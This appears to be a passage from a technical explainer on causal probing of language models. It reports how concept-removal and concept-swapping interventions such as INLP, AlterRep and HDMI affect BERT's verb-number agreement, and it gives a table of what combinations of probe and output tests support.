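They tested BERT on choosing between singular and plural verbs. In a sentence about "the boy with the keys", the target property is the number of "boy", which determines the verb, and the other property is the number of "keys", which should not matter. They compared removing the subject's number with changing it from singular to plural or the reverse. These are the results at the last layer:

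| Intervention | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | swaps number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | swaps number, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that, after INLP, the probes still gave one of the values a probability of about 0.83 on average. AlterRep uses the same linear probes as INLP but moves the activations to the opposite side of the probes' boundaries. With most settings, it made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, which is strong evidence that BERT's choice depends on what AlterRep changed. The nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

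These scores may underrate removal. The probes were trained on activations from ordinary sentences, in which every subject is singular or plural, so their confidence may not be meaningful when the activations contain neither value. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that it is inherent in removing a property that has no natural absent state. Grammatical number is such a property, unlike a striped background, which an image can lack. For properties like number, swapping one value for the other is closer to a real counterfactual pair than removal is.

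*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to newer language models, including Llama 3 8B. Its method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and was generally more reliable than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods. None of these four methods is a concept eraser, so the results don't show whether removal has become more reliable.

### What the combined results support

Every test above requires someone to choose the concept first. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) warns that explanations based on a fixed set of concepts may miss important parts of a model's computation. A classifier that passes every test for reliance on backgrounds may still rely on a watermark that nobody tested for.

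The table applies when the tests use new examples and sampling error is unlikely to explain the results. "No excess" means that the concept edit changes the outputs no more than the control edit does, and that the interval for the difference is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful effect.

| Probe on the penultimate layer | Output result | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance | Concept edits change outputs more than control edits | The layer carries the concept and the outputs depend on it, though perhaps not through the traces that the probe found |
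| Above chance | No excess | The concept is readable but has no important effect on these outputs; a refitted output layer might use it |
| At chance | The scores or answers predict the concept | The probe failed, because the outputs can't contain more information about the concept than the layer does |
| At chance | Concept edits change outputs more than control edits | The outputs depend on the concept; the probe may have missed it, or the layer may combine it with other features, as in the XOR example |
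| At chance | No excess | The tests found no important dependence for these data and edits |
| Above chance overall, at chance within task labels | Rates differ overall but not within labels | The task label may explain all the differences; only counterfactual pairs can rule out effects that cancel |
| At chance overall, above chance within task labels | Rates are equal overall but differ within labels | Overall independence may hold, but equalized odds does not |
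| Any result | Worst-group accuracy rises and no pairs are available | The classifier handles the broken correlation better, but the concept may still affect its scores |
| Above chance | Erasing the concept changes outputs more than a matched control | The output layer uses something the eraser removed, which may include task features |
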